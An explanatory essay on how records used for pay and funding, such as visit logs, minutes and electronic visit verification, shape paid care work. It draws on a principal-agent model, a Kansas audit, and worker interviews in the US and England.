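# How automated measurement of care work for pay and funding affects care

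## What is measured when care is paid by the record

Paid care includes home help for older and disabled people, childcare, nursing and therapy. Governments, insurers and employers pay for much of it without seeing it. They increasingly decide what to pay from records kept by software: when a worker arrived, how many minutes a visit lasted, how many children attended, how an observer scored a classroom. Each of these is a proxy measure, something countable used in place of good care, which is hard to count. Basing pay on these measures can change both the care and the working day of the person who gives it.

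In an invented but ordinary morning visit, a care worker has thirty minutes with a woman of 84 who lives alone. At the door the worker opens an app, which logs who she is, where she is and the time. She helps the woman wash and dress, which takes about fifteen minutes, and ticks "personal care" on a list. The morning tablets take another five, and she ticks those too. For the remaining ten minutes they talk. The woman slept badly, her sister has stopped phoning, and last night's supper is still on the kitchen counter. The worker checks out and the app logs the time again.

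The record of the visit contains two times, a location and two ticks. The conversation is recorded only if the worker types a note, and notes contain little detail. In *Is it recorded in the notes?*, a study of end-of-life care, staff described the same problem with much more serious conversations, including those about where a patient wished to die. "A lot of it is not recorded," one said. Staff lacked the time to write these conversations up, and the detail was hard to capture on paper.

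Information missing from the care record can matter even by clinical standards. Daily Nurse (2023) reported that Maryam Zolnoori's team at Columbia University School of Nursing audio-recorded 126 conversations between home nurses and 47 patients, then added features of the talk to a model that predicts which patients will need an emergency department visit or hospital admission. The trade publication McKnight's reported that this improved the model's predictions by 26%. Only eight of the patients had such an emergency, so a larger sample could change that figure considerably.

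### Relational care, and why it resists counting

Relational care is care whose value lies partly in the relationship, including attention, conversation, trust and knowing the person. *Improving InterRAI care processes in long-term care homes* notes that there is no generally agreed definition, though most include attentiveness and some give and take between the two people. Kartupelis (2026), in *The Development of Relational Care in Formal Care Services for Older People*, treats the give and take as central. She describes five ways a care worker, Sally, might help a resident, Joan, to dress. A task list would record all five in the same way. In the first, Sally takes whatever clothes are in the drawer and hardly speaks. In the second, she checks that the colours go together and chats about the weather. In the third, she asks about a brooch and hears about a niece's wedding, and in the fourth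 she also hears about Joan's own. In the fifth, Joan asks Sally about hers.

Kartupelis argues that none of these versions need take longer than the others, as long as Sally and Joan already know each other. Most of her research comes from care homes, where a worker can look in again later, and home care offers fewer such chances. Still, the relationship seems to matter a lot in both settings. *Understanding client satisfaction in elderly care* cites earlier research in which attention to the relationship improved the quality of care more than attention to the task did, both in clients' homes and in institutions. *Determinants of the quality of care relationships in long-term care*, a systematic review, includes fourteen studies reporting that clients and staff valued seeing the same person over time. The reciprocity it describes could be as small as a client offering the worker a drink.

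Folbre (2017), in *The Care Penalty and Gender Inequality*, gives several economic reasons why care is hard to count. Needs are unpredictable. Ten minutes of talk may be right on the morning after a bad night and an intrusion the day after, so nobody can write the correct amount into a contract. Several people usually share the work, which makes it hard to say whose effort produced the result. The person who receives care also helps to produce it, so a worker whose clients do badly may be a poor worker, or may have clients who refuse to eat. Health services researchers call this co-production. *Under what circumstances can immigrant patients and healthcare professionals co-produce health?* sets out the view, held by some of them, that co-production separates every service from every manufactured product.

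The benefit also comes late and often goes to somebody else. Folbre cites an estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one adds more than $250,000 to the present value of students' lifetime income. Those earnings arrive decades after the lessons, and she regards the estimate as a lower bound because it rests on test scores alone. Care of the very old lacks even that kind of evidence, because they have no later earnings to measure. In *What Care Produces*, Folbre describes the output of care as human capabilities, such as health and social connection, and concedes that these outcomes are harder to define and measure than anything with a market price.

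### The records that decide money

Payers therefore count something nearer to hand. Five kinds of record do most of the work.

| Record | What it captures | How money follows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | That a particular worker was with a particular client between two times | The payer matches the claim to the visit record | Everything inside the visit |
| Minutes | The length of a visit, a therapy session or a day's care | A price per minute, or a higher payment above a threshold | What the worker did with the time |
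| Points | A fixed number for each type of visit or task | Pay or a productivity target depends on the total | Differences between two visits of the same type |
| Attendance | Whether a child was there | The subsidy follows the days or hours attended | What the child did there, and the cost of a place that stood empty |
| Scored interaction | A rating of some exchanges between staff and the people they look after | The rating affects funding or a contract | Exchanges outside the sample, or off the scale |

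Electronic visit verification, the American system for Medicaid home visits, is the clearest example of a presence record. British home care relies on both minutes and tasks. IMPACT's *New models of homecare and re-ablement* notes that providers of publicly funded care are more likely to work on a "time and task" basis.

Somebody must decide which minutes count before care can be measured in time, even though minutes look like the most objective of the five measures. Contact time means the minutes a worker spends with the client, leaving out travel, notes and meetings. *Nurses' activities and time management during home healthcare visits* (Vaartio‐Rajalin, Näsman and Fagerström, 2019) analysed 196 observation sheets from two municipal home care organisations and found that nurses spent about 38% of a shift in direct contact with patients and 50% on indirect work. A funder who paid those nurses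 only for contact time would pay for less than two fifths of the shift. *Home Health Nursing Care Time for Patients with Parkinson's Disease* timed twenty visits by video and sorted the time into help with daily living (76%), medical care (10%) and record keeping (14%), but relied on written notes for 15% of the time because the nurse was helping the patient to bathe or use the toilet.

Talk is even harder to time because it happens during other activities. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *The work pattern of personal care workers in two Australian nursing homes*, followed care workers for 173 hours, partly to support activity-based funding. At first they recorded only when each activity started, assuming that it ended when the next began. After a week they had to change the method because workers were talking while doing something else. Talk took up 59% of working time, overlapping with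 the other categories, and workers spent about two hours of each eight-hour shift talking with residents. More than two thirds of all activities lasted under a minute.

Most systems that turn such records into payment use clocks, location data and fixed rules, with little that anyone would call artificial intelligence. Machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data, is used mainly to flag unusual bills in claims review and to score interactions. Some researchers now apply it to conversations during care. *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia* sets out a plan to record three routine home visits per patient, with microphones clipped to clothing, and to search the speech for early signs of dementia. The recordings are meant for screening rather than payment, but a payer could use the same equipment to score the conversations.

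### The case for keeping them

The first reason to measure care is fraud. An agency can bill for a visit that never took place, and a client with dementia may be unable to dispute it. Folbre argues more generally that people who need care "are less likely than other consumers to get what they pay for". They are often too young, too ill or too frail to judge the service or to leave, and a third party usually pays. Without some record, the payer has only the provider's word. Auditors and taxpayers can also reasonably expect to know that public money bought something.

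Comparing providers also requires records. *Variations in levels of care between nursing home patients* draws on a time study of 1,204 residents of Norwegian nursing homes and sheltered housing. Trained staff had logged face-to-face minutes in 16 categories, which the researchers grouped into five, including communication, to examine whether people with similar needs got similar amounts of care. The study also shows that minutes of talk can be counted with some effort, at least for a limited period and when no payment depends on them.

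Workers have their own reason to want a record. Centre for Care's *No time for that! Practicing relational care in the UK homecare sector* (2024) reports interviews with home care workers, many of whom were out for fifteen hours to earn seven or eight hours' wages because employers commonly leave travel between clients unpaid. A log that ran from the first visit to the last would be evidence in a dispute over the minimum wage, but one that stops whenever the worker leaves a client's house gives her much less evidence.

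### Goodhart's law and the multitask problem

The record may stop reflecting the care once pay depends on the record. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that any pattern seen in the statistics tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him and describes the general case, in which people push a metric so far that more of it does no good or does harm. AI researchers see the same pattern when they train a system on a stand-in for what they want.

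Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out one way this happens. Most earlier economic models of incentives gave the worker a single task, so the only question was how strongly to reward it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described his career as a move away from that narrow view. When a worker has two tasks, pay also affects how the worker divides attention between them. This creates the multitask problem, in which paying for the measured part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured part.

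In symbols, a worker spends t₁ minutes on a measured task and t₂ on an unmeasured one. The employer sees only

x = t₁ + ε,

where ε is random error with variance σ², such as a forgotten tick or a phone without signal. Pay is a fixed sum β plus a rate α on the record, so w = αx + β. The worker's payoff is then

αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ².

C is the burden of effort on the worker, and the last term is the worker's loss from having an uncertain income, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r. Because C depends only on the total time spent on the two tasks, a minute of talk tires the worker as much as a minute of washing, but only washing is paid, at rate α. If α is above zero, however small, the worker therefore spends all their time on washing, the measured task. The worker is content to do both only if α = 0.

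Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured by the homeowner, but whose courtesy and attention to detail cannot. If, as they assume, the job is worth nothing when the contractor entirely neglects the unmeasured qualities, the best contract pays a flat sum, even if the contractor does not mind risk. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentive should be on any other task that competes with it for time.

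### The thirty-minute visit in numbers

Washing without conversation is worth something, so the home visit calls for a gentler assumption. Suppose its value to the client, in points, is

V = 30t₁ − t₁²/2 + 20t₂ − t₂²/2,

with t₁ the minutes on washing and tablets and t₂ the minutes of talk. Each minute of either helps a little less than the one before. The best way to share out thirty minutes is 20 and 10, which gives 550 points.

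If the employer now adds 10p for every recorded minute of washing and tablets, a worker who cares only about pay and effort stretches those tasks to fill the half hour and earns an extra £3. Recorded time rises from 20 minutes to 30, but the value of the visit falls to 450.

An official could have adopted that rate in good faith. Among full half-hour visits made before the rate existed, more recorded care went with better care, up to 20 minutes. Visits with 18 recorded minutes were worth 546 points, and those with 12 were worth 486.

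The weakness of a flat wage is that a worker may do less. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will work willingly up to some limit and need an incentive only beyond it, so how much they do under a flat wage depends on that limit.

| Pay | Washing and tablets (minutes) | Talk (minutes) | Value to client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, 30 willing minutes | 20 | 10 | 550 |
| Flat wage, 25 willing minutes | 17.5 | 7.5 | 494 |
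| Flat wage, 20 willing minutes | 15 | 5 | 425 |
| 10p per recorded minute | 30 | 0 | 450 |

The two schemes serve the client equally well at just under 22 willing minutes. The flat wage is better above that point, and the rate is better below it, since a long silent wash is better for the client than a visit in which the worker spends a third of the time in the car. The choice therefore depends partly on how many willing minutes workers give, which the record of a visit cannot show.

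### Where the model may not fit

The result leans heavily on the idea that the two tasks compete for time. Sally and Joan's conversation took place while Joan was dressing, and the Australian care workers talked through much of their other work. Holmström and Milgrom allow for this in a more general version, where the best rate on the measured task is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

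B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ shows how much more tiring it becomes as the worker does more of the other. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate falls, possibly to zero. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises. Either can happen in care, depending largely on the schedule. A worker with enough time can chat while doing up a client's buttons. But a worker quoted by Centre for Care, whose visits last fifteen to thirty minutes, said that when clients begin to chat, "that's where the problem starts because the time is ticking".

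Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does what is easy to measure and another does the rest. Centre for Care describes a similar arrangement, in which a companionship worker on four-hour shifts arrived as the hurried home care workers were leaving and often helped them finish. Relational care gives a reason to doubt that the work can be divided cleanly, because much of the trust grows while the care worker is washing the person.

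In the model, the worker also receives the rate directly. But in many care systems, the funder pays an agency by the minute or the visit, and the agency pays the worker by the hour. The incentive then affects the worker through her rota, which has shorter visits and tighter gaps between them, even if she is indifferent to bonuses.

Holmström and Milgrom's worker is willing to work but has no preference between the tasks, whereas care workers clearly prefer some tasks to others. Suppose the worker on the thirty-minute visit values each point of the client's benefit at 1p. Moving the first minute from talk to washing reduces that benefit very little, but each further minute reduces it more, so at the 10p rate she stops after five. The visit then has 25 recorded minutes, five minutes of talk and a value of 525. If she values each point at 5p, she moves only one minute. If she values each point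 at 1p and the rate doubles to 20p, she cuts the talk altogether. How far motivation can offset the rate depends on the strength of each.

The interviews suggest that the offset is real and comes out of workers' own time. Some visited lonely clients outside working hours, against their employers' instructions, because nobody else would. The interviews cannot show how common this is. Folbre calls such workers "prisoners of love" because their attachment to clients makes it hard for them to threaten to leave, and so to bargain for the paid time that would make the extra visits unnecessary.

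## Electronic visit verification in American home care

Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund jointly, is the American health programme for people on low incomes and many disabled people. The health policy organisation KFF estimates in *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026) that more than five million people use it for home care. The workers who help them wash, dress and eat earned a median of $13.02 an hour in May 2020. Federal law now requires these workers to prove their visits through electronic visit verification (EVV), and a claim without a recorded visit may go unpaid.

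### The mandate

Congress required electronic visit verification in section 12006 of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. By then, the inspector general of the federal health department had spent a decade reporting weak controls in personal care (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021, *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*). In a 2016 advisory, the office counted more than 200 investigations of fraud or patient harm since late 2012 and proposed basic rules, such as requiring each claim to name the worker and the date.

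The Act lists six items that a state's system must verify for each visit:

- the type of service
- the person who received it
- the date
- the location
- the worker
- the times at which the service began and ended

States decide nearly everything else, though the Act calls for systems that are "minimally burdensome". MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, described five arrangements in *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019), ranging from states that let each agency choose its own software to states that build a single system themselves. The mandate does not cover group homes with round-the-clock staff, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicaid for the federal government.

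The federal government penalises states, which can lose up to 1% of their federal matching funds, and states decide how to penalise agencies. The deadline for personal care was January 2020, but every state except Tennessee obtained another year. The deadline for home health care, which includes nursing, was in 2023.

### From check-in to payment

Kansas started early, in 2012, and its procedure is on record in detail because federal auditors examined it in HHS Office of Inspector General's *Kansas's Implemented Electronic Visit Verification System Could Be Improved* (2024). An ordinary visit goes like this:

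1. The worker arrives and checks in, either on a phone with GPS or by calling the system from the client's own touch-tone phone.
2. The software identifies the client from the phone's position or the caller ID. It brings up the services that the client may have, and the worker enters an identification number and confirms what she will do.
3. At the end of the visit she checks out the same way, and the software creates a claim from the two contacts.
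4. If one of the six items looks wrong, the software attaches an exception. A "critical" exception, such as a client whose authorised hours have run out, blocks the claim. An "informational" one, such as a check-in away from the client's address, lets the claim through with a notice attached.
5. The worker's employer reviews and approves the claim, and a managed care organisation, an insurer to which the state pays a fixed monthly sum per client, pays it.

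When a worker's phone is dead or she forgets to check out, she tells her employer, and someone in the office types the visit into a web page. This manual edit gets her paid, but nobody can verify it electronically because it is made after the visit.

Equipment varies by state. *Views of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) among home-based personal assistance services consumers* (Gallopyn and Iezzoni, 2020) describes a small box in one client's home that gave the worker a code to phone in, and tablets that stayed in the home. In the three states that Miller and colleagues studied, workers entered one number for all personal care at the end of a shift. A visit in which the worker bathed the client would therefore produce the same entry as one in which the two spent an hour silently in separate rooms. Kansas records individual tasks, which gives auditors slightly more detail about the visit.

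The last link is the match between claim and visit. Some states long treated a missing visit record as something to sort out later. CMS has been encouraging them to reject the claim instead, as Terzaghi (2026), in *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification*, a presentation for the trade association National Alliance for Care at Home, explains. Missouri has done so since April 2026, and Ohio, North Carolina and Texas have similar rules. CMS also measures each state by a ratio:

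match rate = paid claims with a complete visit record ÷ all paid claims.

A state can raise that ratio by getting more workers to check in or by refusing to pay for visits that lack a record, whether or not the visits took place.

### Where states differ

GPS and voice recognition are both optional under federal law. Anyone who knows a worker's identification number can use it, so a client could dial in for a worker who stayed at home. Voice recognition makes that harder. A landline call establishes where the caller is, but a mobile call does so only if the phone also reports its position, for example by GPS.

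Ohio required GPS on the device it issued, and one worker there had to check in within 100 feet of a set point. Illinois preferred landlines. Some states use geofencing, drawing a boundary around approved places and reviewing any check-in outside it. *The Real Story Behind Electronic Visit Verification*, a hostile blog post from 2022, says these reviews often delay the worker's pay.

Voice checks can fail when the client has a speech impairment. Whenever one worker's phone could not pick up her client's voice, she had to use the web page, which her training had barely covered. Her visits would look worse in the data than those of a colleague whose client speaks clearly.

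The Act covers services that require an in-home visit, which makes carers who live with the client an awkward case. *ADvancing States' Electronic Visit Verification* lists a federal bulletin on the question; states may exempt such carers, and not all have made the same choice. Self-directed care, in which the client rather than an agency hires, trains and dismisses the workers, is harder still. In some programmes these workers may be relatives. The system records the arrivals and departures of agency and self-directed workers in the same way. When a record is wrong, an agency worker has to get the office to correct it, while a self-directed worker generally has to correct it herself.

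### What workers and clients reported

In summer 2018, Gallopyn and Iezzoni interviewed 21 disabled clients and 20 paid workers about home care in general, and 13 of the clients and ten of the workers brought up EVV. Some had never used it and were describing what they expected. Miller and colleagues interviewed 12 clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas who had used EVV, each by telephone for about an hour. Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification*, a 2021 report for the research institute Data & Society, drew on 20 workers and clients around the country, along with advocates and activists.

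The most direct harm to care came at the start of the shift. Some clients needed the toilet as soon as the worker arrived, but waited while she logged in. One explained that she waited because a late login led to a wrong logout and threw off the whole record. Another client said the steps took her workers three to four minutes a shift. Workers also worried about the end of the shift. One who was cleaning out a client's refrigerator when her time ran out would sometimes stop to call in, then go back and finish. With paper, she would have written 4:00 and left at 4:15. She worked the extra fifteen minutes unpaid under both systems, but the electronic system interrupted her work and made the client anxious about the time.

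Clients had also been flexible about workers' hours. One told Gallopyn and Iezzoni about workers who took two buses, arrived fifteen minutes late and wanted to leave ten minutes early. She thought it wrong to hold them to the clock, and said that EVV "takes away from the relational piece of it". Another wanted to get washed and dressed quickly and start the day, and feared having a worker sit there "killing time" until the shift officially ended. The state would then be paying for time without care, which EVV is meant to prevent.

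These arrangements depended on slightly false paper timesheets. The client sees the hours as an allowance and thinks a good worker is worth some flexibility in how they are spent, while an auditor sees the public being charged for 25 minutes that nobody worked. Both are right about the facts, but the hard question is who should decide how a client's hours are spent. EVV settles that question in the auditor's favour, though nobody has discussed it with the client.

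Workers complained most about pay. Calls failed to connect, or the system logged the wrong time for them. Some workers also had to submit paper timesheets, and when these disagreed with the electronic record, payroll used the electronic record. One client said that when the device misread a location, pay could arrive one to three weeks late. In Ohio, where the median wage for this work was $11.41 an hour, a delay like that can cause a worker to miss a bill. Several workers left, and one who was legally blind and deaf in one ear lost her job because she could not use the system. Her client said officials never tried to find her another way to record her hours.

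Other clients felt confined to their homes. Even when a care plan allowed help elsewhere, EVV sometimes required shifts to begin and end at home, which did not work for a client who was at work when the shifts changed. Case managers had to approve new locations in advance and sometimes refused, and some clients were afraid to request too many. One of Gallopyn and Iezzoni's interviewees described clients as "prisoners in our own homes." Older rules are partly responsible. Many programmes never paid for help outside the home, but workers and clients had quietly ignored this restriction. Gallopyn and Iezzoni also note that EVV enforces a restriction that already existed. Changing the software would not remove it.

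Privacy complaints were strongest where GPS was in use, and many interviewees did not know whether it was being used. A client whose attacker was still stalking her after a sexual assault had to give her real address instead of the post office box she used for safety. A worker living in a domestic violence shelter quit because she did not want the app on her phone. Some clients objected to giving their Social Security numbers, which one said had to be entered on an unencrypted website. Mateescu calls the general effect "ambient criminalization", meaning that the monitoring treats workers and clients as suspects and makes them more cautious in daily life, even when nobody accuses them.

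Still, nine of the 23 people who raised EVV with Gallopyn and Iezzoni saw some good in it. One client, whose worker had skipped tasks, liked that a worker who did not stay would not get paid. One worker liked it because she kept losing her timesheets but never her phone. Miller and colleagues' interviewees thought EVV could help older clients with failing memories keep track of who came and when, and that it made better records than paper when it worked. A client in Ohio said that workers and clients objected to the tracking, not to clocking in.

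The favourable views came disproportionately from agency care. All four satisfied workers in Gallopyn and Iezzoni's study worked for agencies, and so did the workers of three of the five clients who saw some use in EVV, although only four of the 13 clients had any agency involvement. This makes sense because an agency client may not know which stranger is coming, and EVV provides some supervision. A self-directed client already supervises her workers, so she bears the burden of EVV with little of the benefit. One client suggested making EVV optional, which would suit her but would also exempt a client and a worker who have agreed to split the money for visits that never happen.

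### What the interviews cannot settle

All this evidence comes from about 60 people. The researchers found many of them through disability groups, unions and personal contacts, where people with a complaint are probably easier to find. In the two studies that give details, most clients directed their own care. The interviews give specific, believable accounts of how EVV can hurt care and pay, but they cannot show how often this happens. There is also no baseline for pay, because nobody counted the mistakes that paper timesheets produced. The worst payment delay in Miller and colleagues' report ran from April to June 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting much office work.

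None of the three studies measured the quality of care. The "reduced quality" that Miller and colleagues report is the judgement of the people they interviewed. That judgement deserves weight, since a client knows whether she had to wait for the toilet, but nobody compared missed visits, falls, hospital admissions or staff turnover before and after EVV arrived. A researcher could compare trends in clients' health between early and late states, since Kansas began in 2012, Illinois in 2014 and Texas in 2015, while many others waited until the federal deadline. Differences between the systems, and the pandemic in the late states, would make the result harder to interpret. The federal government's own evaluation will not fill the gap. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Use of Electronic Visit Verification Data for Medicaid Personal Care Services* (2024) announces a study of how complete the data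 are and how states use them against fraud.

### Does it stop fraud?

The case for EVV is strongest as a way to prevent billing for visits that never took place. KFF reports that state fraud units obtained 298 convictions involving personal care attendants in fiscal year 2024, down from an average of well over 400 a year from 2015 to 2022, before EVV was fully in place. These cases also fell from 43% to 36% of the units' convictions, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to a general decline in convictions. Medicaid home care gained more than 750,000 users between 2019 and 2023, so there were also more visits that could be billed falsely.

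This is suggestive, but convictions are only a proxy for fraud. They follow an investigation and a prosecution, so some of the 2024 cases must concern visits from years before. The count also depends on how many cases investigators open. If EVV made fraud easier to detect, convictions could rise at first while fraud fell.

The Kansas audit examined a random sample of 105 of the 3.5 million claim lines that Medicaid paid between January 2021 and April 2022, each covering one or more visits. The auditors found a problem with EVV itself in nine, and estimated from this that about 9% of all claim lines had such a problem, with a range of roughly 4% to 14%. In 30, they found that Medicaid should not have paid all or part of the claim, for an estimate of 28%.

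What had gone wrong in those 30 is instructive:

| Problem | Claim lines (some had more than one) |
|---|---|
| A task that the client's care plan did not include | 20 |
| Missing or incomplete background check for the worker | 8 |
| Excessive or inaccurate time for the tasks | 4 |
| Incomplete assessment of the client's needs | 2 |

Most of these errors have little to do with whether the worker came. Kansas's software had the worker's list of tasks but never compared it with the care plan. It accepted a record of 5 hours 48 minutes on which the only task was bathing, for a client allowed 15 minutes of bathing a day. The auditors did not say that these errors were fraud. The worker who recorded only bathing may have done little for most of the visit, or may have done other useful work without recording it. One of the disallowed tasks was making a meal for a client whose plan did not include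 meals. The worker may have made up the entry, or may have cooked because the client was hungry. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that Kansas check tasks against plans automatically, and Kansas agreed. This would catch padded claims, but it would also make it riskier for a worker to cook an unplanned lunch and record it honestly.

The auditors also found that the software attached an exception to every claim line in the sample. Kansas did not require agencies to enter their schedules, so the software could not match any visit to a scheduled one. Agencies could ignore informational exceptions, and many told the auditors that they approved claims in bulk unless a critical exception appeared. The unreviewed exceptions included two check-ins or check-outs from the wrong location and two claims for services that the worker was not authorised to provide.

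The Congressional Budget Office projected that EVV would save $290 million over ten years, or about $6 a year for each of the 4.8 million people whom Miller and colleagues say it affects. That total is less than the $317 million that Kansas's audited claims cost in sixteen months. Public Consulting Group's *Addressing Program Integrity in an Expanding Provider Market* (2025), which urges the health system for American veterans to adopt EVV, puts the savings much higher, at 3% to 7% of home care costs. The firm sells services to governments and has an interest in the answer. At 3%, Kansas alone would save about $7 million a year, roughly a quarter of the projected annual savings for the whole country, though it has only about 1% of the population. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, even if the budget office counted only the federal share.

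Neither is a measurement of what happened. Ten years after the Act, Terzaghi's association is asking Congress for an official study of whether EVV has saved anything. The association represents the agencies that bear the cost, so it presumably hopes the answer is no, but the question is fair. Any saving would need to be weighed against the cost of running the systems and the time workers spend on them. MACPAC's *Medicaid Program Integrity* (2026) adds that a small minority of providers commit most fraud, waste and abuse. This can be an argument against tracking everyone, or for it, since investigators need some way to find that minority.

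### The edit rate as a second proxy

Federal attention to home care fraud grew sharply in 2026. CMS took action in several states and in April announced that providers in all 50 would have to prove again that they qualify for Medicaid. Minnesota began checking claims for 14 services before paying them. KFF's annual survey of state officials also covered the subject, in *States' Use of Program Integrity Tools in Medicaid Home Care* (2026), published in October. Pressure on EVV is heading toward closer scrutiny of manual entries. In advice that Terzaghi quotes, CMS encouraged Maine to investigate providers with "an unusually high number" of visits entered or adjusted by hand.

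This makes sense because the easiest way to bill for an invented visit is to type it into the system. In Kansas, auditors followed one client's records for a month and found 29 manual entries, none with a stated reason. The advice to Maine also concerns reviews after payment, where a person can ask for an explanation, rather than automatic refusals.

But the edit rate measures several things at once. Three of the four sampled Kansas claims that an agency had entered by hand included a reason: the check-in feature was down, the app did not work, or the worker's phone had run out of minutes. Rural agencies have poor signal, and clients who go out or cannot speak clearly produce more corrections than clients who stay in and speak into the phone.

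Suppose a state has 1,000 agencies, of which 20 are fraudulent, and a high edit rate turns up in 12 of the 20 and in 98 of the 980 honest ones. Investigators who check all 110 flagged agencies will find fraud in 12, or about 11%, compared with 2% if they picked agencies at random. The flag is therefore useful, but about nine in ten of the agencies it picks out are honest. Flagging an honest agency does little harm if it leads to a phone call, but a great deal if it stops the agency's payments.

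Agencies that know about the flag can try to avoid it. A fraudulent agency can have someone check in properly from the client's address and leave. If six of the 12 do that, investigators find six frauds among 104 flagged agencies. An honest agency can lower its rate of manual edits by discouraging workers from reporting errors. Workers then go unpaid for time they worked, because they need a manual edit to be paid when the system fails. The agency can also avoid clients whose visits are hard to record, which harms the clients who most need help outside the home. Agencies have a clear incentive to do both, but no published study has yet traced either response.

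Firms already sell software that builds on these signals. In *Program Integrity solutions*, the vendor HHAeXchange advertises tools that flag check-ins outside the permitted area and rank providers by fraud risk. Terzaghi wants clear thresholds for manual edits, and proposes excluding visits from an agency's score when a software failure beyond its control prevented a check-in. New Mexico deals with poor signal by issuing tablets that store up to seven days of visits and upload them later. Both the exclusion and the tablets would make the edit rate a better measure of what investigators care about. In ADvancing States' *Medicaid HCBS Program Integrity Strategies* (2026), associations of state officials ask for fraud controls that reflect the nature of the work, including that some workers may support one person day and night.

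### Workers' own records

The same timestamps could help an underpaid worker if she could see them. Interviewees told Miller and colleagues that they had no way to look up the times after logging in and out. One worker on a union bargaining committee heard that the payroll system was too old to print hours worked on a payslip. She did not believe it and suspected that the point was to stop workers from checking. Only the agency and the state had the records. These records were also incomplete, since several workers in Illinois had to clock out while travelling with a client, and the state did not pay for that time.

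In *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (2025), Ming, Tolera and colleagues worked with 11 home care workers and 15 advocates in New York State to adapt WeClock, an open-source phone app that gives workers their own record of the working day. The app logs location and movement and prompts the user for notes. The data stay on the worker's phone, and she decides whether to share them.

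*Understanding the Technological Landscape of Home Health Aides*, a 2022 review of 48 apps for these workers, classed 25 as only monitoring the aide in the client's home. Of those 25, 17 did so through GPS visit verification.

Ming and colleagues found that individual workers learned something from looking back over their days, but that the data was most persuasive in aggregate. The pilot mainly confirmed what advocates already knew about working conditions, which is useful for persuading legislators but less useful to a worker who is short on this month's pay. Workers wanted immediate help, while advocates were thinking about campaigns that take years. Workers were also more willing than the advocates expected to share their data with employers, and more careful with information about their clients. Their caution was reasonable, because a location log good enough to support a claim for unpaid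 hours will also show where each client lives.

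## Home care paid by the minute in England

In much of England, councils buy home care by the minute and many agencies pay their workers only for the minutes logged, so electronic visit records determine how much is paid for a visit as well as whether it is paid for. In the United States, a similar system called electronic visit verification is mainly used to determine whether Medicaid pays for a visit.

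Councils fund most home care in England, but by 2013, 97% of home care workers were outside the public sector, working for agencies or directly for clients. The agencies compete for council contracts, largely on price.

### From council contract to pay packet

In *Taking worker productivity to a new level*, Moore and Hayes (2017) studied two neighbouring councils in the south-west of England, which they call Authority A and Authority B. In 2014 and 2015 they interviewed council officers, agency managers and the company that supplied the monitoring software.

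A council commissions a visit, such as half an hour each morning to help a client wash and dress, and an agency puts it on a worker's rota. The worker logs in and out by calling from the client's landline, much as in Kansas, and the software compares both times with the rota. In a council office, Moore and Hayes saw a screen that showed whether a named worker, whom the council did not employ, was inside a client's house, and the next column added up the cost of the visit.

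The software produces the agency's invoice from those two calls. Authority A generally paid only for visits recorded in the system. It investigated any that ran more than 10% over, and refused to pay for extra time that its officers thought unjustified. The agency is therefore paid only for contact time, and must use that money to cover travel, training, supervision and its office. In Authority B, the most an agency could charge was £14.20 an hour. The local manager of a national agency that paid its workers at least £7.45 an hour said the sums were impossible. That agency lost the contract, and reported that one of the winners had bid £12.20.

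In 2016, 58% of home care workers had zero-hours contracts, under which the employer need not offer any work and the worker need not accept it. If a client goes into hospital, the worker loses the wages for those visits. Guaranteed hours offer only limited protection. One worker was guaranteed 37 paid hours a fortnight, but only logged hours counted towards the total, and she had to work for as long as it took to accumulate them.

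### A day's rota in numbers

*The Electronic Monitoring of Care Work* (Moore and Hayes, 2018) quotes a worker who had recently worked from 7am to 2pm, made six visits and been paid for 3¼ hours. She called it a fairly typical day. The rota below is invented to fit those totals.

| Time | Activity | Paid minutes | Unpaid minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00–7:30 | Visit 1 | 30 | |
| 7:30–7:45 | Travel | | 15 |
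| 7:45–8:30 | Visit 2 | 45 | |
| 8:30–8:45 | Travel | | 15 |
| 8:45–9:15 | Visit 3 | 30 | |
| 9:15–9:30 | Travel | | 15 |
| 9:30–10:00 | Visit 4 | 30 | |
| 10:00–12:15 | Travel and a long gap | | 135 |
| 12:15–12:45 | Visit 5 | 30 | |
| 12:45–13:30 | Travel and a short gap | | 45 |
| 13:30–14:00 | Visit 6 | 30 | |
| **Total** | | **195** | **225** |

Suppose the agency pays £13 for each hour of contact time. That is above the legal minimum of £12.21 an hour that applied from April 2025 to workers aged 21 and over. She earns £42.25 for the day. What this comes to per hour depends on which hours count:

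effective hourly wage = contact rate × contact time ÷ working time.

Minimum-wage law counts travel between clients as work, but gaps between appointments are harder to classify. Kennedy's law thesis *Invisible Labour* (2026) describes a 2020 case in which 17 home care workers in north London won more than £100,000 from an employer that had not paid them for travel. The employment tribunal also counted gaps of up to 60 minutes as work, because a worker who has to leave again as soon as she gets home has had no rest.

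| Hours counted | Length | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Contact time only | 3 h 15 min | £13.00 |
| Contact time, travel and gaps of up to an hour | 4 h 45 min | £8.89 |
| The whole shift | 7 h | £6.04 |

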